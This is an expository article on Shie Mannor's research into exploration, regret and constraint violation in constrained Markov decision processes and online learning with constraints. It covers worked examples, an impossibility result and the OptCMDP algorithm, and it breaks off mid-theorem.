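# Shie Mannor's work on exploration and regret in constrained Markov decision processes

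## Learning under a constraint, and two ways to count violations

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) mathematically models step-by-step decisions in which an agent tries to minimize one expected total while keeping other expected totals within fixed limits. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, use it to describe tasks with a safety requirement, such as driving a car to its destination quickly while staying on the road and under the speed limit. Shie Mannor, a professor of electrical engineering at the Technion in Israel according to the Technion's *Mannor, Shie*, co-wrote two of the main theoretical studies of how an agent can learn under such limits, one with John Tsitsiklis and Jia Yuan Yu in 2009 and one with Yonathan Efroni and Matteo Pirotta in 2020. The results of such studies depend a good deal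 on how one counts violations of the limits, and the two natural ways to count them can give very different answers.

### The model

In a Markov decision process (MDP) without constraints, an agent is in one of a set of states at each step and picks an action. The action has a cost, and together with the current state it determines the probabilities of the next state. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) consider MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, $H$. An episode is one run of $H$ steps from the starting state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it may change from step to step. The expected total cost of an episode under the policy $\pi$ is denoted $V_c(\pi)$, where the expectation covers randomness in both the environment and the policy.

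A CMDP adds further costs $d_1,\dots,d_I$, the constraint costs, each with a budget $\alpha_i$. The problem is then

$$\min_{\pi} V_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{d_i}(\pi) \le \alpha_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,I.$$

(Many papers maximise a reward instead and require the constraint totals to stay above a threshold. Apart from the signs it is the same problem.)

The smallest interesting case has one state, one step and two actions. "Fast" has an objective cost of 0 and a constraint cost of 1. "Slow" has an objective cost of 1 and a constraint cost of 0. The expected constraint cost must not exceed a budget of 0.5. A policy is a number $q$, the probability of choosing fast, so its expected objective cost is $1-q$ and its expected constraint cost is $q$. The best policy uses the largest $q$ the budget allows, which is 0.5, and has an expected objective cost of 0.5. Without randomising,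 the agent would have to choose slow, with an objective cost of 1.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Under constraints, the best policy may have to be random and may depend on where the agent starts, as a two-state example in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. Suppose that only the first step counts. In the left state, moving right earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on the constraint, while staying put gives 0 on both. The right state gives 1 on both. The expected constraint score must be at least zero. An agent that starts in the left state half the time can always move right, because its starts in the right state offset the negative scores. If it starts in the left state three quarters of the time, its best policy stays put there with probability two thirds and earns 0.5 on average. The best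 permitted deterministic policy earns 0.25.

An agent needs only a limited amount of randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, which deals with long-run average costs, proves that, under a condition on how the states connect, an optimal policy never has to randomise in more states than there are constraints. Even so, randomising can be hard to defend in practice. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which raises awkward questions of accountability. But requiring a deterministic policy can worsen performance, and it also makes the problem harder to solve, since merely checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

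Adding the costs together with fixed weights and solving the resulting ordinary MDP may not solve the constrained problem. In the small example, let each unit of constraint cost count as $\lambda$ units of objective cost, so that going fast has a combined cost of $\lambda$ and going slow has a combined cost of 1. The agent should always go fast if $\lambda < 1$ and always go slow if $\lambda > 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ every policy ties, including those that break the budget, so no weight singles out the coin flip. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that, with the right weights, the solution of the CMDP is among the policies that minimise the combined cost, but many other policies can share that minimum without solving the original problem.

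### Why learning is harder than planning

When the transition probabilities and costs are known, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the best policy. Efroni and colleagues credit this result to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. In the learning problem, the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the costs. It picks a policy, plays it for one episode, observes what happens, and picks again, for $K$ episodes in all. A budget limits an expected total, which the agent can only estimate, so it cannot check in advance whether a policy is within budget.

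Being careful is not enough to avoid violations. Suppose the budget is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the agent faces two unmarked buttons, knowing that one is fast and the other slow but not which is which. Whatever its policy, it presses one of them with probability at least one half. If that button turns out to be fast, the agent's first policy is well over budget. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) state in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that, in general, nobody can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless they make further assumptions.

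One such assumption is that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. Efroni and colleagues prefer not to rely on this. They let the agent exceed its budgets while it learns but require the sum of the violations over all episodes to stay small, so it matters how the violations are added up.

### Regret and violation

Regret is the standard measure of what learning costs. It compares the learner, episode by episode, with a benchmark that a fully informed agent could have followed from the start. In a CMDP the benchmark is $\pi^*$, the best policy that respects the budgets. If the learner plays $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret and its violation are

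$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V_c(\pi_k) - V_c(\pi^*) \big), \qquad \text{Viol}(K) = \max_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V_{d_i}(\pi_k) - \alpha_i \big).$$

Both of these are signed sums: an episode can contribute a negative amount. The alternative is to count only the positive part of each term. With $[x]_+ = \max\{0, x\}$,

$$\text{Reg}_+(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ V_c(\pi_k) - V_c(\pi^*) \big]_+, \qquad \text{Viol}_+(K) = \max_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ V_{d_i}(\pi_k) - \alpha_i \big]_+.$$

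With several constraints, each formula for violation takes the worst one.

It may seem odd that regret for an episode can be negative, since that means doing better than the best policy. In an ordinary MDP it cannot happen. In a CMDP, though, the benchmark is only the best *permitted* policy, and a policy that breaks the budget can beat it. The small example, with its budget back at 0.5, has one policy of this kind:

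| Policy in the episode | Objective cost | Regret | Constraint cost | Amount over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Slow | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose a learner alternates between fast and slow for 100 episodes. It is over budget by 0.5 in each of its 50 fast episodes and under by 0.5 in each of its 50 slow ones, so its signed violation is 0 and its positive-part violation is 25. Its regret is likewise 0 when signed and 25 when only positive parts count. By the signed measures, this learner performs perfectly, even though it breaks the budget in half of its episodes.

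Efroni and colleagues, who introduced the distinction for CMDPs, call this effect "error cancellations". An upper bound on the positive-part sum is also an upper bound on the signed sum, because dropping negative terms cannot make a total smaller. The reverse does not hold, as the alternating learner shows. Müller and colleagues saw similar behavior in simulations, where standard algorithms swung back and forth across the limit, so the errors shrank on average while individual policies kept violating the constraint.

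In the one-step example, it is not obvious that the alternating learner is worse than one that flips a fair coin every time. Over 100 episodes, the coin-flipper also chooses fast about 50 times, yet its violation is zero on either measure, because the budget applies to an expected total and each flip has an expected constraint cost of exactly 0.5, however it lands. Neither measure counts bad luck within an episode.

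The difference is clearer in longer episodes, such as ones with 100 such choices and a budget of 50. An agent that flips a coin at every step incurs a constraint cost close to 50 in nearly every episode, with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that alternates between all-fast and all-slow episodes incurs 100 in one episode and 0 in the next. Both average 50 per episode, but the difference matters a great deal if the constraint cost is heat in a machine or the dose of a drug.

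Whether the signed measure is good enough depends on the harm. If the constraint cost is money and only the yearly total matters, a cheap week offsets an expensive one. The signed measure also suits an agent that trains in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. The alternating learner's 100 policies are right on average, because choosing one at random amounts to flipping a fair coin, and its user could deploy that mixture. Problems arise when the agent learns in the real world. Müller and colleagues point out that driving too cautiously next time does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the examples of power grids, where repeated overloads wear out equipment, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

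The anaesthesia example also shows a weakness of the positive-part measure. The measure prevents episodes under the budget from offsetting those over it, but it still adds up the violations. One episode that exceeds the budget by 10 therefore counts the same as 100 episodes that each exceed it by 0.1, even though the single large violation could be catastrophic for a patient.

Offsetting is less objectionable in the objective, where an unusually good episode can reasonably compensate for a poor one. Müller and colleagues accept that in practice one might count positive parts for the constraints and signed amounts for the objective, but they add that this would not improve their theoretical results. Regret and violation have to be read together, because a learner can have zero positive-part regret by always going fast, or zero positive-part violation by always going slow, without having learned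 anything.

The terms for these measures differ between papers, but the underlying idea is the same. Müller and colleagues, like Zuo and colleagues, call the signed measures "weak" and the positive-part measures "strong". *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard" violation for the positive-part measure, and *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses "cancellation-free".

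### What a sublinear bound means

Theoretical results in this field are usually upper bounds on regret and violation in terms of the number of episodes, $K$. The usual goal is a sublinear bound, one that grows more slowly than $K$. A typical example is $\sqrt{K}$. If a learner's positive-part violation is at most $\sqrt{K}$, it is at most 100 after 10,000 episodes, an average of at most 0.01 per episode. After a million episodes it is at most 1,000, an average of at most 0.001. The average tends to zero, although the total may grow without limit.

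For the alternating learner, positive-part violation is about $K/4$, so it grows linearly and averages about 0.25 per episode however long the learner runs. The learner's signed violation never exceeds 0.5. A learner can therefore satisfy a sublinear bound on the signed measure while breaking the budget in half of all episodes.

A sublinear bound on the positive-part measure limits how often serious violations occur. Müller and colleagues show this by counting. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, each episode that exceeds a budget by at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the sum for that constraint, so if the sum is at most $B$, there can be at most $B/\varepsilon$ such episodes. With the bound of $\sqrt{K}$ and a tolerance of 0.1, that allows 1,000 bad episodes out of the first 10,000, or 10%, and 10,000 out of the first million, or 1%. The permitted number grows, but its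 share of all episodes falls towards zero. Müller and colleagues therefore speak of safety in most episodes, not all.

The violations need not become smaller, either. A learner could flip the fair coin in every episode except those numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the perfect squares, when it goes fast. Its positive-part violation after $K$ episodes is about $\sqrt{K}/2$, which is sublinear. The learner violates the budget less and less often, but it never stops, and the thousandth violation is as large as the first.

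A growth rate is not very informative about short runs, because published bounds generally leave out constant factors, which can be large and tend to increase with the number of states, actions and steps. Suppose the full bound is $C\sqrt{K}$. Any learner can exceed a budget by at most $H$ per episode, so its violation over $K$ episodes is at most $HK$. The $C\sqrt{K}$ bound is tighter than this only when $K$ is larger than $(C/H)^2$, which is a million episodes if $C$ is a thousand times $H$.

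## 2006 to 2009: constraints against an arbitrary opponent

The agent in the previous section does not know its environment, but the environment stays the same from one episode to the next. In many problems the environment changes. For example, a wireless transmitter with a limit on its average power consumption needs more power when other users crowd the channel, and it cannot predict what they will do. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Online Learning with Constraints*, studied the worst case, in which an arbitrary opponent influences both the rewards and the constraint costs. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, extended this work and added an experiment. They found that the learner cannot in general do as well as it could have done with hindsight, however long it plays, and they worked out what it can achieve instead.

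### The game

A learner plays a long series of rounds against an opponent called Nature. In each round, both simultaneously choose an action from a finite list. The pair of actions determines the learner's expected reward and its expected penalty, which is the constrained quantity. There are no states, so an action affects later rounds only through the running totals of reward and penalty. The learner knows the payoff tables and remembers all past rounds, but has no model of what Nature will do next. Nature may act at random, follow a pattern, or respond to the learner's past play in the most harmful way.

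The learner aims for a high average reward, but its average penalty must converge to an allowed set. With one penalty and a budget $c_0$, the average penalty may not exceed $c_0$ in the limit. This must hold with probability one for the actual sequence of play (hence "sample path"), whatever Nature does. Only the average counts, so rounds with low penalties offset rounds with high ones, much as in the signed violation of the previous section.

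To define a benchmark, let $q$ be the frequencies with which Nature has used its actions by the end. Suppose the learner had known $q$ in advance but had to use one mixed action throughout, that is, the same probabilities $p$ in every round. The most it could have earned within the budget is the reward-in-hindsight,

$$r^*(q) = \max_p \{ R(p,q) : C(p,q) \le c_0 \},$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the expected reward and penalty. Mannor and colleagues assume that for every $q$ some $p$ meets the constraint. Without this assumption, Nature could keep playing a $q$ against which every response breaks the budget.

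The learner can secure the minimum of $r^*(q)$ over all $q$ against any opponent. The open question was whether it can do better against a less hostile opponent, earning $r^*(q)$ for whatever $q$ occurs. James Hannan had proved in 1957 that it can if there are no constraints.

### A game in which hindsight is out of reach

With a constraint, it sometimes cannot. The counterexample has two actions for each player and a budget of 0:

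| | Nature plays left | Nature plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays top | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Learner plays bottom | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

Top always earns more than bottom, but it incurs a positive penalty when Nature plays right. Let $q$ be the frequency of right and $p$ the frequency of top. The average reward is then $p-(1-p)q$ and the average penalty is $2pq-1$. Both increase with $p$ (the penalty does so whenever $q$ is above zero), so the best permitted $p$ is the largest one that keeps the penalty at or below 0. If $q \le 1/2$, the learner can always play top. Otherwise it has to stop at $p = 1/(2q)$. Putting these values into the reward gives

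$$r^*(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \le 1/2, \\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2q} - q & \text{if } q > 1/2, \end{cases}$$

which stays at 1 up to the midpoint and then falls to 0 at $q=1$.

Suppose that Nature plays right for 1,000 rounds and then left for 1,000. In hindsight $q$ is 1/2, and a learner that always played top would have earned 1 per round with an average penalty of 0. Halfway through, however, that learner has an average penalty of 1, and Nature may never switch. A cautious learner plays top only half of the time while Nature plays right. It earns 0 per round in the first half and 1 per round in the second, for an average of 1/2. Its average penalty ends at −1/2, well under budget, but the learner gains this slack too late to use it.

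A single stretch of 1,000 rounds makes no difference to a long-run average, so Nature has to keep repeating the trick over longer stretches. In the proof, Nature first plays right until the learner's overall frequency of top is 3/4 or less. This phase must end, because a learner that stayed above 3/4 forever would have a long-run average penalty of at least 1/2. Nature then plays left for as many rounds as the first phase lasted, and starts again.

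At the end of each cycle, Nature has played right in half of all rounds, so the reward-in-hindsight is 1. But when the learner last came down to 3/4, after $t'$ rounds, it had played bottom in at least a quarter of them. The left phase that follows lasts at most $t'$ rounds, so when it ends, those bottom rounds still make up at least an eighth of the total, and each earned at most 0. The average reward at the end of every cycle is therefore at most 7/8, which is at least 1/8 below $r^*$, so the learner's average regret does not tend to zero.

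If the budget were 1 instead of 0, the constraint would never bind and the learner could play top. But the impossibility holds even for linear cost and constraint functions, as *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) points out.

### The best attainable target

The learner's averages combine results from different periods. If a period with $q=0$ and reward 1 is followed by an equally long one with $q=1$ and reward 0, the averages are $q=1/2$ and reward 1/2. The learner matched $r^*$ in both periods but falls short of it overall, because the graph of $r^*$ lies above the straight line between the two points. For matching a target in each period to guarantee matching it overall, the target must be convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

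Mannor and colleagues therefore replace $r^*$ with its convex hull $r^c$, roughly the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. In the example, $r^*$ is 1 at $q=0$ and 0 at $q=1$ and never drops below the line between these points, so $r^c(q) = 1-q$. At $q=1/2$ the target falls from 1 to 1/2, which is what the cautious learner earned. This is a large reduction, but the new target is still higher than the 0 that the learner could secure against the most hostile opponent.

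The proof that the learner can attain $r^c$ uses David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on games with vector payoffs. A player can steer the average payoff into a closed convex set, whatever the opponent does, if for every mixed action of the opponent the player has a response whose expected payoff lies in the set. Here the vector consists of the reward, the penalty and a record of Nature's action. The target set contains all combinations in which the penalty is allowed and the reward is at least $r^c(q)$. For every $q$, the best permitted response earns $r^*(q)$, which is at least $r^c(q)$, so Blackwell's condition holds. The responses would also exist with $r^*$ in place of $r^c$, but the set would not be convex, so the theorem would not apply.

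With a single constraint, no higher continuous target is attainable. Mannor and colleagues show this by having Nature play the $q$'s that make up the hull in long blocks, starting with those against which extra budget would earn the learner most. In the example, an extra unit of penalty is worth one unit of reward while Nature plays right and nothing while it plays left, so Nature plays right first. The learner would like to exceed its budget in the first block and make up for it in the second, but Nature might never switch, so the learner must be close to its budget when the switch comes. It could save budget for the second block, but extra budget is worth nothing there. The learner can therefore do no better than keep to the budget in each block, which earns it the hull. This argument requires ranking the blocks by the value of extra budget, and Mannor and colleagues could not extend it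 to several constraints.

Blackwell's theorem shows that a strategy exists but does not make it easy to compute. A more explicit strategy uses calibrated forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other percentage. The learner makes calibrated forecasts of Nature's next action and plays the best permitted response to each. Over the rounds with forecast $q_i$, Nature's actual frequencies are close to $q_i$, so the learner earns about $r^*(q_i)$ and stays within budget. Its overall reward is a weighted average of these values, which is at least $r^c$ at the overall frequency by the definition of the hull.

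Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin (2014), in *Opportunistic Approachability and Generalized No-Regret Problems*, proved that the same strategy attains $r^*$ itself when Nature's behaviour settles to fixed frequencies. The forecasts then converge to a single $q$, so there is nothing left to average over. The learner does not need to know beforehand whether Nature will behave this way.

The difficulty disappears when the penalty depends only on the learner's action. The permitted mixed actions are the same for every $q$, and each earns a reward that is linear in $q$. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so $r^*$ is its own convex hull and the learner can attain it. In one of the paper's examples, the learner earns 1 for matching Nature's choice of two actions and 0 otherwise. The learner's first action has a penalty of 1 and its second has none, and the expected penalty may be at most 1/2.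 If $q$ is the frequency of Nature's second action, $r^*(q)$ is the larger of $q$ and 1/2, which is convex. A fixed CMDP, even one unknown to the agent, resembles this case because the expected penalty in an episode depends only on the agent's policy.

### From theorem to algorithm

Mannor and colleagues acknowledged the practical problems. General theory gave a convergence rate of $t^{-1/3}$ for the averages, or $T^{2/3}$ for the total over $T$ rounds, while the best conceivable rate was $t^{-1/2}$. Blackwell's method requires finding the point of the target set nearest to the current average, and they had no efficient way to do this. Known methods for approximately calibrated forecasts took exponential time per round.

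Their experiment therefore used two heuristics that lack the full guarantee. The task was to save power in a computer. Every 16 milliseconds, a controller decides whether and when to put the processor to sleep before the next scheduled interrupt (a signal that the processor must handle). The reward is the share of the interval that the processor sleeps before anything wakes it. If an unscheduled interrupt arrives during sleep, the user has to wait for the processor to wake, and the controller incurs a penalty of 1. The data came from MobileMark 2005, a benchmark that simulates an average Windows user, and covered 90 minutes with more than 500,000 interrupts.

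One heuristic gives more weight to actions that have done well in the past, scored as reward minus $\lambda$ times penalty. Here $\lambda$ acts much like a Lagrange multiplier, which turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by moving the constraint into the objective. The heuristic doubles $\lambda$ whenever the average penalty is over budget and halves it otherwise, within set bounds. The other heuristic, the tracking forecaster, predicts the next interrupt from past ones, giving recent ones more weight. It plays the best permitted response to its prediction, or the action with the lowest predicted penalty if it is over budget. Its forecasts are calibrated in general only when Nature has two actions, and here Nature had ten.

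When Mannor and colleagues varied the budget, the tracking forecaster saved more power at the same average penalty. It also did better in the detailed comparison at a budget of 0.3. This is modest evidence because it comes from one recorded trace, which no opponent had designed to be difficult.

*Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) solves the theoretical problems of speed and computation more neatly, with a method that needs neither the nearest point in the target set nor calibrated forecasts. The learner keeps a running average of target points, all of which lie in the target set. In each round it solves an ordinary zero-sum game, with payoffs measured in the direction of the gap between this average and its actual average payoff. The solution gives the learner an action to play and an imaginary action for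 Nature. The next target point is the payoff from the best permitted response to that imaginary action. After $n$ rounds, the average payoff's distance from the target set is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is the best possible rate. With linear constraints, each round requires only linear programs.

Bernstein and Shimkin's method attains the hull but does not exploit a predictable opponent. Combining the two took until 2026, when Marinov, Mohri and colleagues' *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* gave an efficient algorithm that does both when all of the opponent's actions stay within a smaller set. It converges at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$. They reach $T^{-1/2}$ when the opponent's action set has at most two dimensions, and leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do so in general. Their algorithm avoids calibration, an advantage because recent work has shown that accurate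 calibrated forecasts in many dimensions always take a very long time to achieve.

Mannor returned to the question of what target to aim for in *Approachability in Unknown Games* (2014), written with Perchet and Stoltz, which considers a learner that does not know the payoff tables. The best target in hindsight is again out of reach. In this wider class of problems, taking the convex hull can set an easier target than necessary, so the three construct more ambitious targets that the learner can still reach.

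### Weaker benchmarks

Many later authors kept the goal of sublinear regret but made the benchmark easier to match. An early example is *Online Learning with Expert Advice and Finite-Horizon Constraints* (2008), by Kveton, Yu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2009 paper. It replaces the single long-run constraint with many short ones, each on the average cost in a window of time. It counts the windows that go over budget, so a window under budget cannot make up for one over it. The learner competes with the best of a given list of expert policies that meet the constraint in all or most windows.

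Their "lazy learner" follows one expert for $L$ rounds before it may switch. If the experts never break a constraint and no window straddles a switch, the learner never breaks one either. If each expert breaks at most $\varepsilon$ constraints per block of $L$ rounds, and at most $s$ windows straddle each switch, the learner breaks at most $(T/L)(\varepsilon+s)$ constraints. With $L=\sqrt{T}$, violations grow like $\sqrt{T}$ and regret like $T^{3/4}$.

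On the same MobileMark trace and a heavier workload, with delays averaged over ten-second windows, the lazy learner met every constraint and came within 2% of the best expert. On the heavier workload, fixed timeout rules that met the loosest delay limit kept the processor asleep at most 5% of the time, less than a sixth of the learner's share. The learner relied on its experts being safe, which Kveton and colleagues ensured by switching to a default action, no power saving, whenever an expert was about to use up its allowance. The method is therefore hard to apply when no safe action is known.

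Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious Regret Minimization*, made the window length a parameter, $K$. In each round their learner picks a point from a convex set and then sees a convex loss and a convex constraint function, both chosen by an adversary. The benchmark is the best fixed point that stays within budget over every window of $K$ rounds. At $K=T$ this is the benchmark of the 2009 paper, and sublinear regret is impossible. For any $K$ that grows more slowly than $T$, their algorithm achieves sublinear regret and sublinear signed violation by adjusting a penalty weight on the constraint. A parameter $V$ between $K$ and $T$ sets the trade-off between regret of order $\sqrt{T} + KT/V$ and violation of order $\sqrt{VT}$. With $K=\sqrt{T}$ and $V=T^{3/4}$, for instance, regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ and violation of order $T^{7/8}$.

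The game with top and bottom shows how much easier the new benchmark is. Suppose Nature plays right for 1,000 rounds and then left for 1,000. Any window of up to 1,000 rounds can fall entirely in the first half, so the benchmark may play top at most half of the time throughout. It earns 0 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, an average of 1/4. The old benchmark was 1, and the cautious learner earns 1/2, so it now beats the benchmark.

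Most of the recent literature sets $K=1$, which requires the benchmark to satisfy the constraint in every round. The bounds are then about as good as those without constraints. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), Sinha and Vaze achieved the optimal result in 2024, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and violation of the same order up to logarithmic factors. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) improves on this when the learner has good predictions of the coming functions. Its bounds replace $T$ with the total prediction error.

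This benchmark also makes it possible to bound the positive-part violation. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) does this with an algorithm that sums only the positive part of each round's violation. A benchmark that never exceeds the budget still satisfies this stricter constraint, but one that offsets rounds over budget with rounds under budget would not.

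Liakopoulos and colleagues object that if the benchmark must be safe in every round, an adversary can disqualify a good strategy with a small violation. In the example, if Nature plays right just once in a million rounds, the benchmark may play top only half the time and earns about 1/2 per round. A learner could earn almost 1 per round without breaking its long-run budget, so matching the benchmark is a weak guarantee.

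Other work keeps the stronger benchmark but aims for only a fraction of its reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that, when an adversary controls both losses and constraints, the best results guarantee sublinear violation and sublinear regret against $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the optimal reward. Here $\rho$ is the safety margin, the amount by which some strategy stays strictly under every budget. The fraction is one half for a margin of 1 and one eleventh for a margin of 0.1. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives a guarantee of this type for CMDPs whose constraints change arbitrarily between episodes. Its bound on violation holds even without a safety margin, but the guaranteed fraction of the reward still depends on the margin.

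## 2020: four algorithms for exploring an unknown constrained process

A learner may be able to match the best permitted policy in a CMDP whose costs and transition probabilities stay fixed, because the 2009 impossibility result does not apply there. At the start of 2020, however, nobody had bounded both regret and constraint violation for a learner that starts with no knowledge of its CMDP.

Many practical algorithms were Lagrangian methods, which penalize constraint cost and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Mannor had worked on one himself. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) subtract $\lambda$ times a penalty from the reward at each step. Their algorithm adjusts the policy quickly and $\lambda$ slowly, raising $\lambda$ while the constraint cost is over its limit. They tested it on six simulated robots whose motors were to use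 less than 25% torque on average. The final policies used between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly over the limit in three cases. Fixed penalties were harder to set. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, a swimming robot still used 32.8% torque, while a running one used 13.9% and got a reward of about zero. With the adjustable penalty, the running robot got a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque.

Tessler and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm converges to a policy that stays within the limit. The proof does not cover how often the robot exceeds the limit before then. Efroni and colleagues point out that nobody had analysed the regret of such methods.

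Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, presented C-UCRL, an algorithm that with high probability keeps every policy it runs during learning within the constraints. It plans with the highest plausible constraint costs to stay safe and the highest plausible rewards to encourage exploration. But it requires the transition probabilities in advance, as when a Mars rover has a model of its own movement but no map of the hazards. It also needs a safe starting policy that visits every state and tries every action there.

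C-UCRL learns slowly. Each episode starts with a fixed number of steps under the safe policy, then runs the newly computed policy for longer than in the previous episode. After $k$ episodes the total number of steps $T$ is proportional to $k^2$, but the number of guaranteed exploration steps is only proportional to $k$. Estimation errors therefore shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$, or $T^{-1/4}$, and regret over $T$ steps grows like $T^{3/4}$.

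Efroni and colleagues drop both requirements and assume only that some policy meets the constraints.

### Planning with occupancy measures

All four algorithms build on the method for solving a CMDP whose costs and probabilities are known. In an ordinary MDP, a planner can work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state. This may fail under a budget, because the best action in one state can depend on how much constraint cost the policy incurs in others.

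The planner can instead choose how often the agent does each thing. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These probabilities make up the policy's occupancy measure. The expected cost of an episode is the sum of each action's cost times its probability, so it is linear in $q$, and so is the expected constraint cost. The problem becomes

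$$\min_q \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,d_{i,h}(s,a) \le \alpha_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The numbers $q$ must also be possible. They cannot be negative, those for the first step must match the starting state, and from then on the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

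For instance, if an action has probability 0.5 at step 1 and leads to state B 60% of the time, it contributes 0.3 to the probability of being in B at step 2. All these conditions are linear, so the problem is a linear program with one variable for each combination of state, action and step.

Dividing each state-action probability in the solution by the total probability of its state gives the policy. If the solution gives state B a total probability of 0.3, with 0.1 for going fast and 0.2 for going slow, the policy goes fast in B one third of the time. The average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy.

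### OptCMDP: optimism about constraints

OptCMDP, the first of the four algorithms, adapts UCRL2, a well-known algorithm for ordinary MDPs. It repeats the same steps in every episode:

1. It estimates each cost, constraint cost and transition probability by its average in the data so far.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate. After $n$ trials of an action in a given state and step, the width is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With high probability, all the intervals contain the true values in all episodes.
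3. It replaces every cost, in the objective and in the constraints, by the lower end of its interval.
4. It looks for the policy with the lowest objective cost that appears to stay within budget, choosing the most favourable transition probabilities from their intervals at the same time.
5. It runs this policy for one episode and adds the observations to its data.

Step 4 needs a larger linear program. The transition probabilities are now unknowns too, and multiplying them by $q$ would make the problem nonlinear. Efroni and colleagues therefore use a single variable for each product, which is the probability of being in a state, taking an action and moving to a particular next state. The confidence intervals then become linear conditions on these variables.

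Optimism about the objective is standard. An agent that is also optimistic about the constraints underestimates the constraint costs, which enlarges the set of policies it considers permitted. This set includes every policy that truly satisfies the constraints, so the best permitted policy is always available and the planning problem always has a solution. But the set also includes some policies that violate the constraints, and the agent may run them.

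In the example with fast and slow and a budget of 0.5, fast has a constraint cost of 1 and slow has a cost of 0. Suppose the agent knows slow's cost but knows only that fast's is at least 0.8. It will go fast with probability $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and exceed its budget by 0.125. Once the lower bound has risen to 0.98, the probability falls to about 0.51 and the excess to about 0.01.

Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, C-UCRL, is pessimistic about constraint costs, so it rules out unsafe policies. But at the start, when any action might have the maximum constraint cost, it may rule out every policy. It therefore needs a safe policy to start from. OptCMDP doesn't need one because it can try unsafe policies and learn from the results that they are unsafe.

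### Why the violations stay small

Let $\tilde V_k(\pi_k)$ be OptCMDP's optimistic estimate of the expected constraint cost of the policy it runs in episode $k$. The amount over budget then splits into two parts:

$$V_d(\pi_k) - \alpha = \underbrace{V_d(\pi_k) - \tilde V_k(\pi_k)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\tilde V_k(\pi_k) - \alpha}_{\text{apparent excess}}.$$

Efroni and colleagues take the estimation error to be never negative, since the estimates err on the low side. OptCMDP runs only policies whose estimates are within the budget, so an episode can exceed the budget by at most its estimation error. This holds for each episode separately, so it bounds the positive-part violation, in which cautious episodes can't offset unsafe ones. Similar reasoning bounds the regret. The chosen policy's estimated cost is no higher than the cost of the best permitted policy, so its true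 cost can be higher by at most the error in that estimate.

The last step is to add up the errors. If an agent tries an action $n$ times, the errors shrink in proportion to $1, 1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt3$ and so on, and these terms add up to less than $2\sqrt{n}$. At each of the $H$ steps, the $K$ trials are spread over at most $SA$ combinations of $S$ states and $A$ actions. The total is largest when they are spread evenly, so it is at most of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Errors about transitions matter more than errors about costs, because a wrong prediction of the next state can distort the estimate for the rest of the episode. This multiplies the total by a factor of $H\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the largest number of possible next states.

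The theorem states that, with high probability, both positive-part regret and positive-part violation are of order

$$\sqrt{S N H^4 K}$$

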